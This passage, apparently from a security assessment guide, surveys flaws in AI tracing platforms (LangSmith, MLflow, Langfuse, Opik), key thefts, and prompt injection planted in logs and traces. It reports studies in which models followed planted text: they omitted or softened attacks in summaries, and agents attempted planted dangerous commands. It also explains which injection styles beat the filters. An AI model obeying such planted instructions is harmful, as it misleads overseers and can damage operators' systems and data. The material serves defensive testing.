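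1. The attacker sends the application a request with a baggage header that names the attacker's server as a destination.
2. The SDK reads the header and adds the server to its list.
3. When the operation finishes, the SDK sends the record to that server too, including the model's inputs and outputs.

The attacker didn't need an account. An application was vulnerable if it passed headers from untrusted callers to the SDK, which LangSmith's `TracingMiddleware` does automatically. The flaw affected the Python SDK from version 0.4.10 until the fix in 0.6.3, and the JavaScript SDK from 0.3.41 until 0.4.6. The fixed versions discard any address or key that arrives in the header. Operators who couldn't update immediately could remove the `baggage` header from outside requests.

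CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25528* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of only 5.8 out of 10. The redirection applies to the operation that the request starts, so attackers would mainly have received records of their own requests. That could still be serious for an application like the support assistant. An Alder user who added such a header to the question about notification settings could have received the model's input, including the Birch passage. The answer had not revealed that passage, so the flaw would have turned an unauthorized retrieval into a disclosure.

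The flaw also let an attacker make the application's server send requests to arbitrary addresses, possibly including internal services that outsiders can't reach. Security testers call this server-side request forgery.

An operator may have a tracing SDK installed without having chosen it. Chainguard's *CGA-f62x-6pg3-83mg* lists a package of Langfuse, a competing platform, as affected by the LangSmith flaw. The listing is a reason to search every installed package for the SDK, including dependencies of other software, though it doesn't prove that the flaw is exploitable in the Langfuse package. Attackers can also tamper with a library before developers install it. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that this happened to a library that forwards model calls.

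### Flaws in the platforms

The most serious published flaw in LangSmith itself let an attacker take over a user's account. Miggo Security's *Hack the AI Brain* traces it to LangSmith Studio, an interface that developers can connect to a server of their choice. A link to Studio could specify the server, and Studio didn't check the address. If a logged-in user opened a link that specified an attacker's server, the browser sent that server the user's session token, the temporary credential that keeps them logged in.

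MITRE's *LangSmith Studio has URL Parameter Injection Vulnerability that Enables Token Theft* (2026) describes an attack that required the user to click a crafted link, but Miggo Security found that visiting a web page that loaded the link in the background was enough. The stolen token expired after five minutes, but a program can copy many traces in that time, and the attacker could repeat the attack. LangSmith can mask chosen inputs and outputs, but Miggo Security warns that traces often keep raw details such as database queries and customer records.

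Miggo Security reported the flaw on 1 December 2025. LangChain, which makes LangSmith, fixed the hosted service that month, though Miggo Security's account gives both 15 and 20 December as the date. Studio now accepts only servers the user has approved in advance.

Red Hat's *Unauthorized access to trace data due to missing authorization validation* (2026) explains that MLflow checked permissions for many kinds of request, but its developers had not registered a check for requests about traces. Any logged-in user could therefore read, change or delete traces from experiments they had no permission to open. This also makes the traces less reliable as evidence, because an insider could have deleted the trace of their own attack. An assessor who relies on traces from an affected server should ask who had accounts on it and whether the operator kept a separate copy.

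A related record, GCVE's *Unauthorized Access to Tracing and Assessment Endpoints in mlflow/mlflow* (2026), reports that even users with the permission level `NO_PERMISSIONS` could read trace information and attach assessments to traces. A false assessment could mislead a reviewer. The flaw affects only servers that use MLflow's basic login system, which Red Hat's products don't use by default, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-15381*. A version number alone therefore doesn't show whether a server is exposed.

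The main risk in Langfuse was to stored keys. OSV's *Improper role-based-access control in Langfuse LLM connection management* (2026) describes how an ordinary project member could change the address of a model connection while Langfuse kept the saved key. Langfuse would then send a test request containing the key to the new address. The catalogue cve.yack.one lists five other Langfuse flaws from 2025 and 2026, including the last two in this table.

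| Platform and feature | Who could attack | What they could do | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith Studio | Anyone who got a logged-in user to open a link or page | Act as that user for up to five minutes | Hosted service until December 2025; self-hosted before 0.12.71 |
| MLflow traces | Any logged-in user | Read, change or delete other teams' traces | Before 3.14.0, with login enabled |
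| Langfuse model connections | A project member | Obtain a stored provider key | 3.68.0 to before 3.167.0 |
| Langfuse single sign-on | Anyone who got a logged-in user to open a crafted address | Possibly take over the account | 2.95.0 to before 2.95.12, and 3.17.0 to before 3.131.0, without an explicit login-check setting |
| Langfuse member lists | A logged-in user who knew another organization's identifier | Read names and email addresses, but no traces | 2.70.0 to before 2.95.11, and version 3 before 3.124.1 |

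Reports and advisories revealed these flaws, not known attacks. LangChain found no evidence that anyone had exploited the Studio flaw. The MLflow trace flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 1 August 2026, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-8147* (2026). Langfuse's maintainers found no misuse of the member lists in 30 days of access logs, which doesn't rule out earlier misuse.

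A platform with few published flaws may have had less scrutiny. A support reply in Arize's *Request for latest Phoenix Server and UI CVE report* reported finding no published vulnerability list for Phoenix and referred users to a security email address. An assessor shouldn't treat this reply as evidence that Phoenix has no flaws.

### AgentSmith was not a trace flaw

AgentSmith, which Noma Security disclosed in 2025, also affected LangSmith, but through a public library where users share prompts and agents. According to The Hacker News, an attacker could publish an agent whose settings sent all model traffic through the attacker's server. Anyone who tried the agent gave that server their prompts, attachments and possibly their OpenAI key. A company that copied the agent into its own account could have kept leaking data without noticing.

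The attacker got this data from new conversations and did not read any stored traces, so tighter permissions on traces would not have helped. Noma Security reported the flaw on 29 October 2024, and LangChain deployed a fix on 6 November. LangSmith now also warns users who copy an agent with such settings.

### Known thefts

Attackers have stolen keys from at least two companies that run such platforms. In May 2026, hackers broke into a cloud account belonging to Braintrust, which sells tools for evaluating and monitoring AI applications. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that the account probably gave them access to customers' keys for model providers. Braintrust confirmed that the breach affected at least one customer, and three others reported suspicious spikes in usage. The company advised all customers to replace their keys.

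The second theft was at Comet, the company behind the open-source platform Opik. Between 24 and 26 October 2026, an intruder used a key from an inactive user account to enter some of Comet's internal test workspaces. Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing*, reports that a flaw in Opik's provider settings then let the intruder take 29 of Comet's own keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. Comet learned of the break-in from a model provider. After reviewing its access logs, it said the intruder had not reached customers' data or keys.

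Comet has not explained exactly how the intruder extracted the keys. But Opik now makes users re-enter the key whenever they change a provider's address, which suggests that the intruder changed the address so that Opik would send the stored key there. Langfuse had already fixed a flaw that allowed the same attack by May. The flaws in LangSmith's SDK, LangSmith Studio and Langfuse all let an attacker set the address to which the software sent secret data.

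Both thefts involved keys, but that is weak evidence that attackers aren't interested in traces, because trace theft is harder to notice. Using a stolen key produces unusual usage that the provider can see, while copying traces may leave no sign except an entry in the store's access log, if the store keeps one.

### Text that misleads a model reading the record

The trace store in the Alder case contains the planted instruction from the Birch document. If an engineer asks a model to summarize the day's unusual traces, that model also reads the instruction. It might then omit the email from its summary or, if it has an email tool, send the engineer's details to the same address.

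Two studies measured this kind of risk with ordinary system logs. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o mini as a security analyst. Depending on the task, the model had to classify each log entry, summarize it or recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 entries for each task, 120 of which recorded an attack, such as an attempt to break into a database. They added misleading text to each attack entry, in a field that an outside attacker could fill. The text succeeded if the model called the attack harmless, omitted it or played it down, or recommended no action.

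There were four kinds of misleading text and four ways of presenting the logs to the model. The first presentation had no protection, and the second marked each field as untrusted data. Of the other two, one added a filter for suspicious phrases and the other added a fixed set of permitted answers. The two most effective kinds of misleading text were false claims of authority and imitations of the log's structure.

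| Task and misleading text | No defence | Marked as untrusted | Marked and filtered | Marked, fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify: false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarize: false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarize: imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend: false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommend: imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
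| Average of all tasks and all four kinds | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Text disguised as encoded data failed on every task, which shows that the model could recognize the attacks when the added text didn't influence it. Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions also failed every time in classification, so a tester who tried only those would have considered the classifier safe.

Fixed answers had the lowest average, but the filter did better against imitated structure in summaries. Each figure is based on about 120 attacks, so the gap between 27% and 38% is close to the margin of error, but the much larger fall from 96% is reliable.

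Misleading summaries were also hard to detect automatically. With no defence, the imitated structure usually made the model leave out the attack or soften its description, and almost never made it state that an entry was harmless. A program that searched summaries for an explicit "harmless" verdict would therefore have missed nearly every misleading summary.

The percentages may not apply to current systems, because GPT-4o mini is an old, small model and the logs were artificial. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier research. It predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time in unprotected classification, but they never succeeded against the real model. An assessor should therefore test the model that the operator uses.

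### When the reader can also run commands

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read cloud logs and could run commands to fix problems. An attacker can often get text into such a log by causing an error, because error messages tend to include the input that triggered them. Shah planted instructions in 32 realistic records and ran each of eight models five times on each record, for 160 runs per model. Ten other records had no planted instructions. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing dangerous ran.

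In the main condition, Shah told the agents they could investigate and fix issues. In a defended condition, Shah also told them not to execute any fixes.

| Model | Planted command attempted | Any dangerous command attempted | Dangerous command on clean records | Planted command attempted when told not to execute fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
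| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The first column counts only runs in which the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it attempted other dangerous commands in 19.4% of runs with planted text and in none of the clean runs, so the planted text probably influenced it. The same comparison shows no such effect for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about as likely to attempt a dangerous command on clean records as on records with planted text.

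Recognizing an attack didn't always prevent harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a planted command as suspicious, but removed its most obviously malicious part and tried to run the rest.

The instruction not to execute fixes worked well for most models, but Llama 3.3 70B still attempted the planted command in 30% of runs. Removing the tools that can make changes is a stronger defence. An agent that can only read logs can't run the command even if it tries to, although it can still write a misleading summary.

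Commercial filters gave almost no protection. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 planted texts, Google's detected none, and an open-source classifier detected one. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect tool results. Shah found that the filters detected the same texts when they appeared without the surrounding log entries, so a filter that passes a test on isolated sentences may fail on real records.

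Neither study used traces from AI applications. Those traces may carry a greater risk, because content capture stores whole documents and conversations, which give an attacker more room than an error message does. Snyk's *arize-trace* (2026) rates an add-on that lets agents read Arize traces as a medium risk for this reason. The rating is based on the add-on's design, not on a successful attack.

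An assessor can still use a model to find traces worth reading, provided the model has no tools that send or change anything. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the fields that support any verdict that a trace is harmless. The assessor should then read those fields and a sample of the traces that the model did not flag. A human reader can be misled too, for example by planted text that looks like a colleague's note, so the store's interface should separate recorded text from reviewers' comments.

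### What to test in the trace store

An assessment that relies on a trace store should also cover the store's security. The tests below need a test project, invented traces and a provider key that gives access to nothing of value.

| Test | Result that should be reported |
|---|---|
| Call the store's interface without logging in | It returns traces or settings |
| Log in with access to one project, then try to read, change, delete and comment on another project's traces | Any of these succeeds |
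| Send the application a tracing header that names the tester's server as an extra destination | The server receives a connection |
| Change a provider's address with the lowest role that can edit it | The store keeps the old key and sends it to the new address |
| Remove a user, then use that user's key | The key still works |
| Read a trace, then look for that access in the store's log | The log has no entry |
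| Put a harmless false instruction in a trace and ask the operator's summarizing model about it | The summary follows the instruction or omits the event |

The first test is worth running because, as Brinsa notes, the open-source version of Opik has authentication turned off by default. A standard installation treats anyone who can reach it as fully authorized. Upgrading adds the rule about re-entering the key, but standard installations relax the check on provider addresses, so an operator has to turn that check on.

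The last test needs repeated runs with and without the false instruction, and should include false authority and imitated structure as well as direct commands. Logs of outgoing traffic help with the tests that involve addresses, and Underhill (2026) recommends in *Hack the AI Brain* that operators also monitor those logs for unexpected requests during normal use.

### Keeping the assessment from creating another target

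Assessors who export traces create a second store, often with weaker protection than the first. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came close to leaking data from such a store (METR, 2026). It publishes some transcripts of agents' work through an online viewer, which in May 2026 accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind it. Queries covered only public data by default, but a bug made unpublished data reachable.

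That database was not supposed to contain data from sensitive models, but someone had added some by mistake. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. Attackers had probed the same part of the site during a wider campaign, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private. METR has since moved its public applications to an environment separate from its internal systems.

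An earlier incident at METR started on a researcher's personal cloud server, which ran a dashboard for controlling agents. A flaw in the dashboard silently turned off its login, and an attacker stole a provider key and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice sooner partly because its evaluations normally use a lot of credits. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, which limited the damage.

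The safest course for an assessor is to read traces where the operator already keeps them and export only the spans that a finding depends on. The operator should redact those spans before export. The assessor should keep them in a store used only for that assessment, and not on public pages or personal devices. The operator must agree before the assessor gives any of them to a hosted model.

The two sides should also list every place that will hold a copy of the traces, including backups and report attachments, and set a deletion date for each. To check that the copies were deleted, the assessor can put a random string in one exported test trace at the start and search all the listed places for it after the last deletion date.
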